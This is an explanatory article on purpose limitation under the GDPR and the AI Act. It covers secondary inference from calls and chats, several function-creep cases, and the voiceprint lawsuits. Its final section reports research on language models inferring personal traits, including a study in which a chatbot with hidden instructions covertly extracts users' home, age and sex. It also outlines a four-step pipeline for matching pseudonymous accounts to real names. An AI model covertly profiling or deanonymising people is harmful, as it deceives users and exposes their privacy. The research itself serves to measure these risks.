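# Whether AI systems can be technically held to a declared purpose

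## Declared purposes, secondary inference and what it means to enforce a limit

Under the data protection rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for a stated reason may not use them in ways incompatible with that reason. Lawmakers wrote the rule for organisations, whose staff can read and follow it. AI systems add a technical problem, because a model that processes people's recordings or messages for one purpose can usually draw other conclusions from them too. It is an open question how far technical means can hold such a system to the stated use.

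Suppose a customer rings her mobile operator to dispute a bill, and an announcement tells her that the operator records calls to handle complaints. One model transcribes the recording, and another summarises the dispute and proposes a refund. But the recording also captures her pitch, pace, pauses and choice of words, which a model could use to estimate whether she is angry and whether she shows signs of depression. A model could also identify her by comparing her voice with other recordings, even if she never gave a name.

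Handling the complaint is the *declared purpose*, the use that an organisation states when it collects data or offers a system. The estimates of anger, depression and identity are *secondary inferences*, conclusions about the caller that the declared purpose does not require. *Function creep* is the spread of data or a system to uses beyond the one that justified its introduction. Secondary inference and function creep can each occur without the other. If an analyst runs a depression estimate on one call out of curiosity, that is a secondary inference but not function creep. If the operator keeps all its recordings to train a better transcription model, that is function creep, although nobody has learned anything more about the callers.

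A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that its developers tuned on many examples, rather than from hand-written rules. It turns its input (here, the sound of the call) into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and computes its answer from that list. The *provider* is the organisation that runs the system and receives the data. In the example, the providers are the operator and any AI company to which it sends its recordings.

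### The rule and the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets out the principle of purpose limitation. Organisations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes".

The operator therefore has to decide on a specific purpose by the time it starts recording. In a 2013 opinion on the same rule in the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's data protection regulators gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. "Handling your complaint" is more specific, though people could still disagree about what it covers.

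A later use for some other purpose is not automatically unlawful, because the test is incompatibility and not mere difference. The operator may go ahead if the caller consents to the new use, or if a law that meets certain conditions permits it. Otherwise Article 6(4) obliges the operator to weigh at least five things:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the organisation
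- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or the replacement of names with codes

Suppose the operator wants to replay complaint calls to check whether its staff quote the refund rules correctly. That use probably passes, because it is closely linked to the original purpose, would hardly surprise the caller and has little effect on her. Now suppose the operator wants a depression estimate for every caller, so that its sales team knows who is likely to give in. Even if it encrypted the scores, the link to the original purpose would be weak, the data would concern health and the consequences could be serious.

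Many proposals fall between these two. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The eData Guide to GDPR*, gives the example of a hardware store that wants to base personal discounts on past purchases. Using an anger estimate to move upset callers up the queue is just as hard to classify, since one could fairly call it part of handling the complaint. Article 6(4) does not weight the five factors, and the organisation that wants the new use carries out the test itself.

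Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if safeguards are in place.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

The GDPR treats the three inferences from the call differently. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, the best known being explicit consent. These categories include health data, and biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour, such as the voice) when an organisation processes them to identify someone uniquely. The prohibition therefore covers the depression estimate and the voice match. Anger is not a special category, so the anger estimate is subject only to the ordinary rules, including the compatibility test.

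The caller never mentioned a diagnosis, so it matters whether Article 9 covers facts that someone deduces. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that it does. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published online declarations naming the partners of people who ran publicly funded bodies. The Court held that the names were sensitive data because a reader could deduce sexual orientation from them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company did not set out to obtain it. *Lindenapotheke* (2024) extended the reasoning to health. A pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and the Court treated the customers' order details as health data because a probable link between the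 medicine and the buyer was enough, even though the buyer might have been shopping for somebody else.

Under these judgments, a depression estimate about the caller is health data as soon as someone produces it, even if it is wrong. The judgments do not settle whether the recording is already health data before anyone runs the estimate. Their reasoning depends on what data can reveal, and a suitable model can find signs of illness in a voice. In *Meta Platforms* the Court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole block. Applied to its limit, this reasoning would make almost every recorded call health data, and ordinary complaint lines would need explicit consent or another exception to operate. That result seems unlikely. In the decided cases, an ordinary reader could draw the inference from a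 name or an order form, whereas inferring depression from a call takes a trained model and yields a probability that may be weak.

In *From Defense to Advocacy*, Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) argue that regulations such as the GDPR focus on data collection and only weakly govern what organisations derive afterwards. They also describe an "accuracy trap", in which people can correct a false fact in their records but have little way to contest an interpretation based on true ones. The Court's judgments partly address this by applying the strictest rules to inferred health data, but they do not extend those rules to the anger estimate or to a guess that the caller is short of money.

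### Emotions at work, and the gap for text

A second law, the EU's 2024 AI Act, prohibits using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions (Article 5(1)(f)). According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), the ban applies within the Act's biometric scope and has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. One reason for the ban, given in recital 44 of the Act's preamble, is that the science behind inferring emotions from biometric data is shaky.

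"Biometric scope" means that the ban covers inferences from the voice, the face or the way a person moves, but not from words alone. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 draw the same line. In the complaint call, the operator may not have a model score the agent's irritation from the sound of the agent's voice, because the agent is at work. This article does not stop the operator from scoring the customer's voice, because she is not at work. Nor does it stop the operator from transcribing the call and asking a language model how irritated the agent's sentences are. The GDPR still applies to both practices, so neither is automatically lawful. But a company could often avoid the AI Act's prohibition by discarding the audio before analysing the call, though how much it would lose by doing so is an empirical question.

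The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the emotion ban unchanged. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the deal that member states confirmed in May changed the rules on AI literacy, conformity assessment, test environments and high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, reports a new ban on "nudifier" apps and describes the Act's main provisions as unchanged. In October, Mukundan and colleagues still described the emotion ban in its original form.

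The amendment did delay some protection for the customer on the call. The Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk where it does not forbid it, and the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

### The pending change to the GDPR

The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council's position keeps the existing one, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Talks cannot begin until Parliament also has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training,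 weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. For now, Articles 5, 6(4) and 9 remain unchanged.

The June draft of the Council's position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), removes any need to run the Article 6(4) test when an organisation reuses data for scientific research. The EU's data protection regulators support this clarification, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Under the draft, research can include work by private companies whose results serve commercial ends, subject to conditions on method, independence and safeguards. An operator that wanted to build a depression detector from old complaint calls would therefore have a reason to describe the project as research, and whether it qualified would depend on how strictly regulators read those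 conditions.

The other passage creates an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets by accident. It would not help the operator much, because the draft excludes data that people supply to a system while it is in use, as well as cases where a developer uses sensitive information about someone's voice in more than an incidental way. For ordinary personal data, Rudl reports that the Council would let companies train AI without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. Parliament may take a stricter position. A joint draft report from two of its committees in June 2026 largely keeps the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

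### One recording, one model, two questions

All of these rules assume that someone can tell one use from another. That used to be fairly easy. In 2015, an operator that wanted to detect depression in callers had to gather labelled recordings of depressed and healthy speakers, train a separate program, test it, and connect it to the phone system. Each step cost money and produced documents, and an auditor who found the program knew what it was for.

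A general-purpose model, one that takes instructions in ordinary language and performs many tasks, removes most of those steps. The operator already runs such a model on every complaint call, so an employee can obtain the depression estimate by adding a sentence to the instructions. The recording, the model, the computer and the employee's authority to use them all stay the same.

Ordinary security does not help here, because it only controls who may open a file. Wei and colleagues give the example of an online shop that guards its purchase records well. The protection keeps hackers out, but it cannot stop the shop's own authorised models from inferring sensitive facts from those records. Deleting the recording after the first task does not fully solve the problem either if the provider keeps the representation, because, for mathematical reasons, a representation good enough for one task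 tends to reveal more than that task needs.

The declared purpose is also too loose for a machine to enforce. A good summary of the call might read "customer is upset; this is the third wrong bill". The model has then inferred an emotion, and most people would accept that as part of handling the complaint. A numerical anger score copied into the marketing database rests on nearly the same inference. To enforce the purpose technically, someone has to translate "handling complaints" into a list of permitted questions, outputs or recipients, and the law contains no such list. Mukundan and colleagues propose something close to one. They want institutions to write down each claim they draw from data about a person, the evidence for it and the uses that the evidence supports. They are concerned with whether the claim is justified rather than whether it is private, but the single claim is a better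 unit for a general-purpose model than the dataset.

Some lawyers think purpose limitation cannot survive, including Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who wrote in 2016 that it "will have to be abandoned". *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), by Biega and Finck, quotes them and argues against that conclusion. Biega and Finck attribute the problem to obstacles that people could work on: nobody has a good way to measure compliance, the GDPR's principles sometimes conflict with one another, removing personal data from a trained model is expensive, and enforcement is weak. They also concede that some repurposing does good. Their example, which is close to the complaint call, is the use of recordings from voice-operated devices to help train programs that predict a speaker's health. People would not always refuse secondary inference. The objection is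 that the caller had no chance to refuse, and Biega and Finck note that even the organisation finds it hard to foresee at the outset what its data will allow it to infer.

### Judging a control

Many techniques promise to keep a system to its declared purpose, and they promise quite different things. Three questions separate them.

Controls differ in whether they prevent an inference or only reveal it. If software on the caller's phone flattened her intonation before the sound left the device, the operator's model would have less information, and some inferences would fail. If the operator instead logged every instruction its staff gave the model, the model could still estimate whether she was depressed, and someone might find out later. The possibility of discovery can deter misuse, but after discovery the operator would still have what it had learned about her.

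*Does the control bind the operator, or only outsiders?* Encrypting the call on its way to the operator protects it from eavesdroppers but not from the operator, which holds the key. In the example, the customer is mainly worried about the operator. A control that the operator installs, configures and can switch off binds the operator no more firmly than a promise would, although it may still stop a careless or curious employee.

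Controls differ in who can check that they work. Sometimes only the provider can. Sometimes a regulator or a hired auditor can, if the provider opens its systems. Occasionally the caller can, or a researcher can on her behalf without asking permission. An operator may truthfully state that its model ignores tone of voice, but the caller has no way to tell that statement from a false one.

Purpose limitation binds the provider, which most security technology does not. But it does not prevent violations by itself, and regulators need evidence to check compliance, such as a dataset, a program, a contract, or a complaint from someone who knows what happened. Adding a sentence to a model's instructions may leave no such evidence, and the caller who got her refund has no reason to complain.

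## How data given for one use came to serve another

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Its privacy notice gave two purposes, quality assurance and complaint prevention, according to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS. Callers did not know that every night a program guessed from the new recordings how each of them had felt.

The Hungarian regulator described the program in a summary of its February 2022 decision, published on the site of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators (EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). The software searched for keywords, estimated each caller's emotional state and ranked callers by likely dissatisfaction or anger. Staff then chose whom to call back from the list. Lewis Silkin's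 *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), another law firm's commentary, adds that the program also measured silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone. The bank ran the program on recordings it already had.

The regulator came across the practice while handling a different matter and opened its own investigation in 2021. The bank admitted that it had not told customers, saying that doing so would have made the announcement at the start of each call too long. It also argued that the software stored no identifiable data, but the regulator rejected this because every call had a number that led back to a customer.

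The regulator found that the bank had breached purpose limitation and several other rules. It fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully. CMS points out that the regulator did not hold such analysis to be always unlawful. The question of purpose is also less clear-cut than the fine suggests. Ringing an unhappy customer to sort out a problem is arguably complaint prevention. But the bank also relied on its interest in keeping customers, which the regulator treated as marketing, and it used the voice analysis to measure staff performance. The bank did not separate these uses in its notice or its legal assessment. It could use the same nightly score for all of them, though "complaint prevention" described only some.

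### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member, describes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) how the charity gradually widened its use of those messages. She was one of the people who approved each change.

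The charity first stored messages so that a second volunteer could pick up a conversation. It then used them to improve volunteer training, which boyd thought was so valuable that not doing it would have been unethical. When more people wrote in than volunteers could answer, the charity analysed the opening messages to decide who was in most danger. Later it gave academic researchers access to conversations from which it had removed identifying details. boyd knew that people in crisis do not read terms of service, so she did not regard accepting them as real consent. She judged each use by whether it helped texters or others like them.

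Some of these uses involved very personal inferences. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes a 2015 talk by the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin. She said that a texter who used the words "sex", "oral" and "Mormon" was questioning whether they were gay. The system existed to prompt the volunteer with better questions, so this guess about sexual orientation arguably served the declared purpose.

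From February 2016, the charity's page for researchers promised that it would never share the data for commercial use: "Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, used archived web pages and public records to trace what happened to that promise. The charity had removed it by 29 July 2017. On 16 November a for-profit company called Loris.ai was founded, with Lublin as chief executive of both organisations, and in January 2018 Loris received a licence to use the conversations. It used them to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand sentiment in chats, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns against the charity's practices. The charity's current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), defends its motives in *Response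 From Crisis Text Line* but does not contest his dates.

The arrangement was public. In March 2018 the charity announced Loris in a blog post, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reproduces, and boasted that it owned most of the company. Few people seem to have noticed, and Eysenbach writes that even the academics on the charity's data ethics committee were apparently not consulted. Reierson published an open letter in November 2021, and on 28 January 2022 Politico ran a story that caused an outcry. Three days later the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. The request, as worded in Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, covers the data Loris had received but not any models it had trained on them.

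The charity first offered a technical defence. Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* explained that software had removed names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and that the charity shared data only in secure environments it controlled. It also cited praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. EPIC (2022) replied that it had praised the sharing of data with academics, that nobody had told it about Loris, and that no scrubbing technique could justify the commercial use. EPIC is right on the narrow question of purpose. Scrubbing makes it harder to find out who wrote a message, but the charity's promise was about how the messages would be used, and it could break that promise even if it kept every name secret.

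boyd voted to create Loris. She hoped it would teach more people how to handle painful conversations, and some of her colleagues saw a source of income for the charity. She has since written that she would vote differently. Trujillo states that the charity made no money from sharing the data and that Loris had not accessed any since early 2020.

### TraceTogether and the police

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a phone app and wearable token that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. According to an opposition member's speech in parliament (Workers' Party, 2021), several ministers promised that the government would use the records only to trace COVID-19 contacts.

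On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the government that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for a criminal investigation. The government changed the programme's privacy statement the same day (Asia Law Network, *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*). The next day the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation (Malay Mail, 2021). He said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances.

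In this case the police already had the power to take the data before the app existed, so the promise was wrong from the start and no one needed to rewrite the terms or write a new program. The government had published source code for the programme to reassure the public (Mothership, 2021), but reading it could not have told anyone about a general police power.

The technical safeguards did little to stop the police because those safeguards had a different aim. According to an official infographic from Smart Nation, the government's digital office, the data were encrypted so that only authorised officials could read them, and the app and token did not collect GPS locations. Such encryption does not keep out police with a valid order, because the officials who hold the key must obey it. Automatic deletion after 25 days was more useful, because officials could not hand over records that had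 already been deleted.

The government admitted its error and promised a law on 8 January in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the site of its digital ministry, MDDI. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) describes the bill of February 2021, which limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual assault. The bill overrode all other legislation, set penalties of up to two years in prison for officials who misused the data, and required deletion after the pandemic. The government deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except for records connected with a murder in May 2020 (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024)).

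The ministry also reported that more than 80% of the population had the app or token by February 2021, up from the 78% Balakrishnan gave in early January. The later figure counts everyone who had ever downloaded the app or collected a token, including anyone who switched it off in protest, so the rise does not prove that people were indifferent to the news.

### Conversations with Meta's AI

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI, its chat assistant, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Meta's example was a person who chats about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. People could adjust their advertising settings, but they could not fully opt out while using the assistant. At launch Meta did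 not apply the change in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

Someone who asks an assistant for a walking route wants directions, and advertising is a second use of the question. Meta would dispute that this is drift, because it gave notice and advertising has always funded its services. Many people were already in the habit of confiding in the assistant when the notice came, though it gave them the chance to stop.

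Meta also said that it would not show advertisements based on conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list closely resembles the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR and, like them, omits debt, divorce and loneliness. Enforcing the list also takes inference, since a system has to recognise that a conversation is about health before excluding it. Excluding topics does not cover what a model could deduce from the conversations that remain. For example, it might infer an addiction when a person asks for alcohol-free bars and then for ways to fill the evenings, even if the person never mentions one. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Meta's systems draw such conclusions.

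### Licence-plate cameras

Data other than speech and text are also reused for new purposes. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their number plates. Police forces and neighbourhood associations buy them mainly to find stolen cars and suspects, and a police force can let other forces search its records.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of logs of Flock license plate searches, which police in Danville, Illinois, had released under a public records request. Officers must enter a reason for each search, and some elsewhere in the country had entered "immigration" or "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Local police were thus running searches that helped federal agents who had no contract with Flock. Illinois law forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement. In August 2025 the state's secretary of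 state announced that Flock had also given federal border officers access to Illinois data, and the company paused its pilot projects with federal agencies.

The use of Flock's cameras changed because more people could search the data, while the cameras kept photographing the same cars. Flock has also added analysis, including searches for vehicles and people by description. Cavedon and Bondank (2026) write in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock promised to read licence plates but built a system that can track dissenters.

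The typed reason revealed the searches but did not prevent any of them. The software accepted whatever the officer entered, and an officer who has read the news coverage can now type "investigation" instead.

### The voiceprint lawsuits

In the United States, much of the argument about voice recordings takes place under one state law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The law requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint, face scan or voiceprint. A *voiceprint* is, roughly, a set of measurements of someone's voice that can distinguish them from other speakers. Victims can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so a class action for many customers can become very expensive.

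Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, claims that Meta took her voiceprint when she used voice functions on Facebook and Messenger. According to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, she relies on a January 2023 change to Meta's privacy policy, which disclosed that voice recordings "may be used to identify you", and on a patent Meta obtained in 2020 for identifying social network users by voice. No court has decided whether Meta made voiceprints of its users. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in 2024 and again in May 2026, in a decision she unsealed in June (MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026)).

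Other cases are at earlier stages. A proposed class action filed in 2026 alleges that Walmart created voiceprints from customers' phone calls without their consent (Kimery's *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (2026)). In May, the law firm Loevy & Loevy filed another BIPA complaint against Meta (*Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026)). It lists earlier biometric cases that Meta paid to settle, including $68.5 million over Instagram and $1.4 billion to the state of Texas, though a settlement is not a ruling that the company broke the law.

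Outside Illinois, a claim can fail because the user accepted the terms of service. On 15 September 2026 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a suit by Nicholas Robinson, a California resident who had accused Meta of collecting his voiceprint during a Messenger call. Robinson sued under an anti-hacking law, and Breyer held that he had consented by accepting Meta's terms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Illinois's BIPA requires a written release, which is meant to prevent that kind of consent.

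Some plaintiffs make a different complaint, that companies used conversations to train AI. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent run by the company SoundHound. She had heard that the call would be recorded, but she alleges that SoundHound kept what she said, including her name and card details, to improve its own models. Another plaintiff alleges that Granola, which makes a meeting notetaker, uses anonymised meeting data for training by default on some subscription plans. Customers can opt out, but other participants cannot if they have no account. Both suits rest mainly on wiretapping laws and are pending.

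### Must a company identify the speaker, or only be able to?

Meta's main defence in the Delgado case is that a recording is not a voiceprint. It argued in 2024 that a voiceprint is "something more" and that Delgado must prove Meta actually used one, Courthouse News reported. Illston disagreed, saying a plaintiff has to allege only that the collection made the company capable of identifying her.

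The test comes from *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case that Meta won in the federal appeals court for the western states. The case concerned "face signatures", strings of numbers that Facebook computed from faces in uploaded photographs, including those of people without accounts, and compared with stored templates of its users. The court examined how Meta made and stored the signatures and found no real dispute that they could not identify anyone, so Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) did not cover them. According to an earlier order in the Delgado case from the Northern District of California, the appeals court, in reaching that result, endorsed the view that BIPA applies to a company that could identify people even if it does not.

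In 2026 Illston applied this reasoning against Meta. Delgado had produced evidence that the company could connect recordings to people through linked accounts and systems that estimate probable matches. That was enough to send the question to trial, according to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if a person enrolled by supplying a sample of their voice under their name. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

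It is unclear whether the data alone must be able to identify the speaker or whether the company's other information counts too. In *Zellmer*, the question was about the data, and the numbers alone could not identify anyone. In the Delgado case, the evidence was about the company and everything else it holds. If a link to an account is enough, almost any voice message from a logged-in user would qualify, and the law would in practice regulate named recordings, whatever measurements a company makes of the voice. That seems to stretch a statute that lists voiceprints but not recordings.

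There is still a good reason to test for capability. Users cannot see evidence of actual use, which is inside the company, and a company that has the capability can start using it at any time. The main objection is that a company can gain a capability without deciding to. A recording that no program could match to a speaker in 2010 may be easy to match now, and under this test the company that stored it would have come under the law without doing anything.

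Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that an Illinois state court has allowed users of Apple's Siri assistant to sue the company as a group, in a case that is still pending. The plaintiffs allege that Siri's speech recognition turns every spoken request into lists of numbers that can identify the speaker. The court did not decide whether this is true. If the plaintiffs prove it and the court accepts that such numbers are voiceprints, then transcribing speech, the declared purpose, would itself count as collecting biometric data.

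The capability test encourages technical controls because it gives a company a reason to make identification impossible, for instance by destroying the features of the voice that distinguish one speaker from another. If only actual use counted, the company could defend itself by promising not to identify anyone. Meta escaped liability in *Zellmer* because its numbers could not be used to identify anyone.

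### Which steps could a technical control have blocked?

These uses changed when an organisation analysed data it already had, gave other people access to it, rewrote its terms or received a legal order. Some cases involve more than one of these.

Budapest Bank ran a new analysis on its recorded calls, and plaintiffs allege that Walmart and Meta also analyzed data in new ways. Technology could most plausibly have blocked this step. If software had removed tone, pitch and speed from the calls before the bank stored them, the nightly program would have had much less to analyze, although it could still have searched for angry words. But someone would have had to make the bank install that software, because the bank wanted the emotion scores.

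Wider access was the decisive step at Flock and part of the change at Crisis Text Line. Ordinary access controls can block it, and Crisis Text Line had them. Loris had to request data, and the charity decided what to release. But the charity had founded Loris and shared a chief executive with it, so the organisation controlling access wanted to grant it. A system that also required a key held by the ethics committee might have stopped the transfer or at least forced a discussion. At Flock, software could refuse searches from police forces outside the state, but it could not easily detect a local officer who runs an immigration search and gives a stolen car as the reason.

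Crisis Text Line also deleted its promise, and Meta changed what it does with conversations by announcing a new policy. A control that enforces the declared purpose cannot prevent this, because the organisation has changed the declaration. Even if every conversation had carried a machine-readable tag listing its permitted uses, Meta could have added "advertising" to the tag. Only a rule can hold an organisation to what it said when it collected the data, for example by requiring fresh consent before it applies new terms to old messages. The exception is data the organisation never received, which it cannot reuse. That protection lasts only as long as the company keeps offering it, and Amazon withdrew an option that had let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings on the device.

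In Singapore, police could get contact-tracing data through a legal order. A contact-tracing system can avoid this if phones compare their own records and no authority can read them, because the authority then has nothing useful to give the police. Singapore kept the ability to decrypt the records because its contact tracers needed to read them, so the limit on police access had to come from legislation. A 2021 law narrowed that access considerably, but parliament could widen it again.

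This sorting rests on a biased sample. The cases came to light through a regulator looking into another matter, a former volunteer reading archived web pages, a precise question from a member of parliament, a public records request and, for Meta's advertising change, the company's own announcement. When an organisation quietly reuses data and no one finds out, there is no decision, article or lawsuit to collect, so the cases cannot show how common drift is.

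The known cases probably give a misleading picture of how data is repurposed. Budapest Bank ran a dedicated program with its own stored results and an impact assessment, all of which an investigator could request. The known cases therefore likely include too few where someone merely added an instruction to a general-purpose model.

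## What models can infer from text and voice

An employee who instructs a general-purpose model to infer something about a person may get a well-founded answer or a confident guess, and the two can look alike. Reliability depends largely on the question. Models are good at inferring a writer's home city or a speaker's sex, and they can often match a pseudonymous account to a named person. The evidence that they can infer emotion or health is weaker, partly because researchers seldom know what a speaker felt or whether the speaker was ill.

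### Where the signal lies

People unintentionally reveal personal details in writing through their word choice, topics and passing references to local things. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains on a discussion site about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". Drivers make that turn mainly in Melbourne, and OpenAI's GPT-4 named the city from the comment.

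Speech carries the same clues as text, plus the sound of the voice. Pitch depends mainly on the vocal folds, and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch) on the shape of the throat and mouth, so both vary with sex, age and build. Articulation, the way a speaker forms vowels and consonants, reveals accents. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's explanation that a speaker sounded Japanese partly because they pronounced "bags" as "bag-su". Illness can alter any of these features, as well as the speed, rhythm and pauses of speech, but so can a bad night's sleep or a cheap microphone.

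A general-purpose model can learn to notice such things without being taught to. Developers train a language model mainly by making it predict the next word in a very large body of text. A post by someone in Melbourne tends to continue differently from one by someone in New York, so a model that picks up on the difference predicts better, even though no one has labelled the posts by city. The model also learns facts, such as where drivers make hook turns, that it can use when asked where a writer lives.

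*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that most audio models share: an encoder that turns the recording into numbers, a projector that converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself. Some designs reduce the sound to a sequence of units from a fixed list, which can lose tone of voice. Others keep a continuous stream of numbers, which preserves tone and other non-verbal cues. Developers have good reason to keep these cues, since tone can distinguish a question from a statement. The language model then processes the numbers from the recording and the words of the instruction as one sequence, whatever the instruction asks for.

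### Personal traits from text

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of whether language models can infer personal traits from ordinary writing. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 randomly chosen profiles on Reddit, where most people write under pseudonyms. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, which took about 112 hours. They then gave the comments to nine models.

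GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It matched most often on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), reached 86.2% on location, and matched least often on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that a model costs a hundredth as much as a human reader and takes less than a hundredth of the time.

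These figures cover people about whom an attentive reader could infer something. The researchers took comments only from forums likely to contain personal details, and they scored the models only on the 1,066 of 1,184 labels they felt reasonably sure of. They inferred the labels themselves from the comments, and the Reddit users never confirmed them, so if someone had posed as a nurse, both the researchers and GPT-4 might have believed it.

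Other features of the test worked against the models. The researchers could see the name of the forum where each comment appeared and could use a search engine, while the models had only the text. On a 2018 competition dataset with known labels, GPT-4 also beat all earlier programs by a wide margin. Larger models matched more labels, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

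The low cost may matter more than the accuracy. No mobile operator would pay staff to read a million complaint chats for hints about customers' incomes, but a model could do it overnight. Removing the obvious clues first would give only limited protection, since GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could find.

Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that asks questions. Its visible task was to be an engaging companion, and its hidden task was to learn the user's home, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less wary than these simulated users. The provider writes the hidden instructions, and a user sees only the friendly conversation.

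### Matching a pseudonymous writer to a name

Traits narrow down who a writer could be, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the writer by name. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts and strip out names, links and account handles. They then gave the summary to a model that could search the web, which cost $1 to $4 a person. The model named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

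For a larger test the researchers built a process whose parts they could measure separately. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, working in four steps:

1. *Extract.* A model summarises what each person's posts or profile reveal, such as jobs, cities and interests.
2. *Search.* Software converts every summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
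3. *Reason.* A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100 or none of them, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks the chosen pair.
4. *Calibrate.* GPT-5.2 states how confident it is, and the attacker keeps only matches above a chosen threshold.

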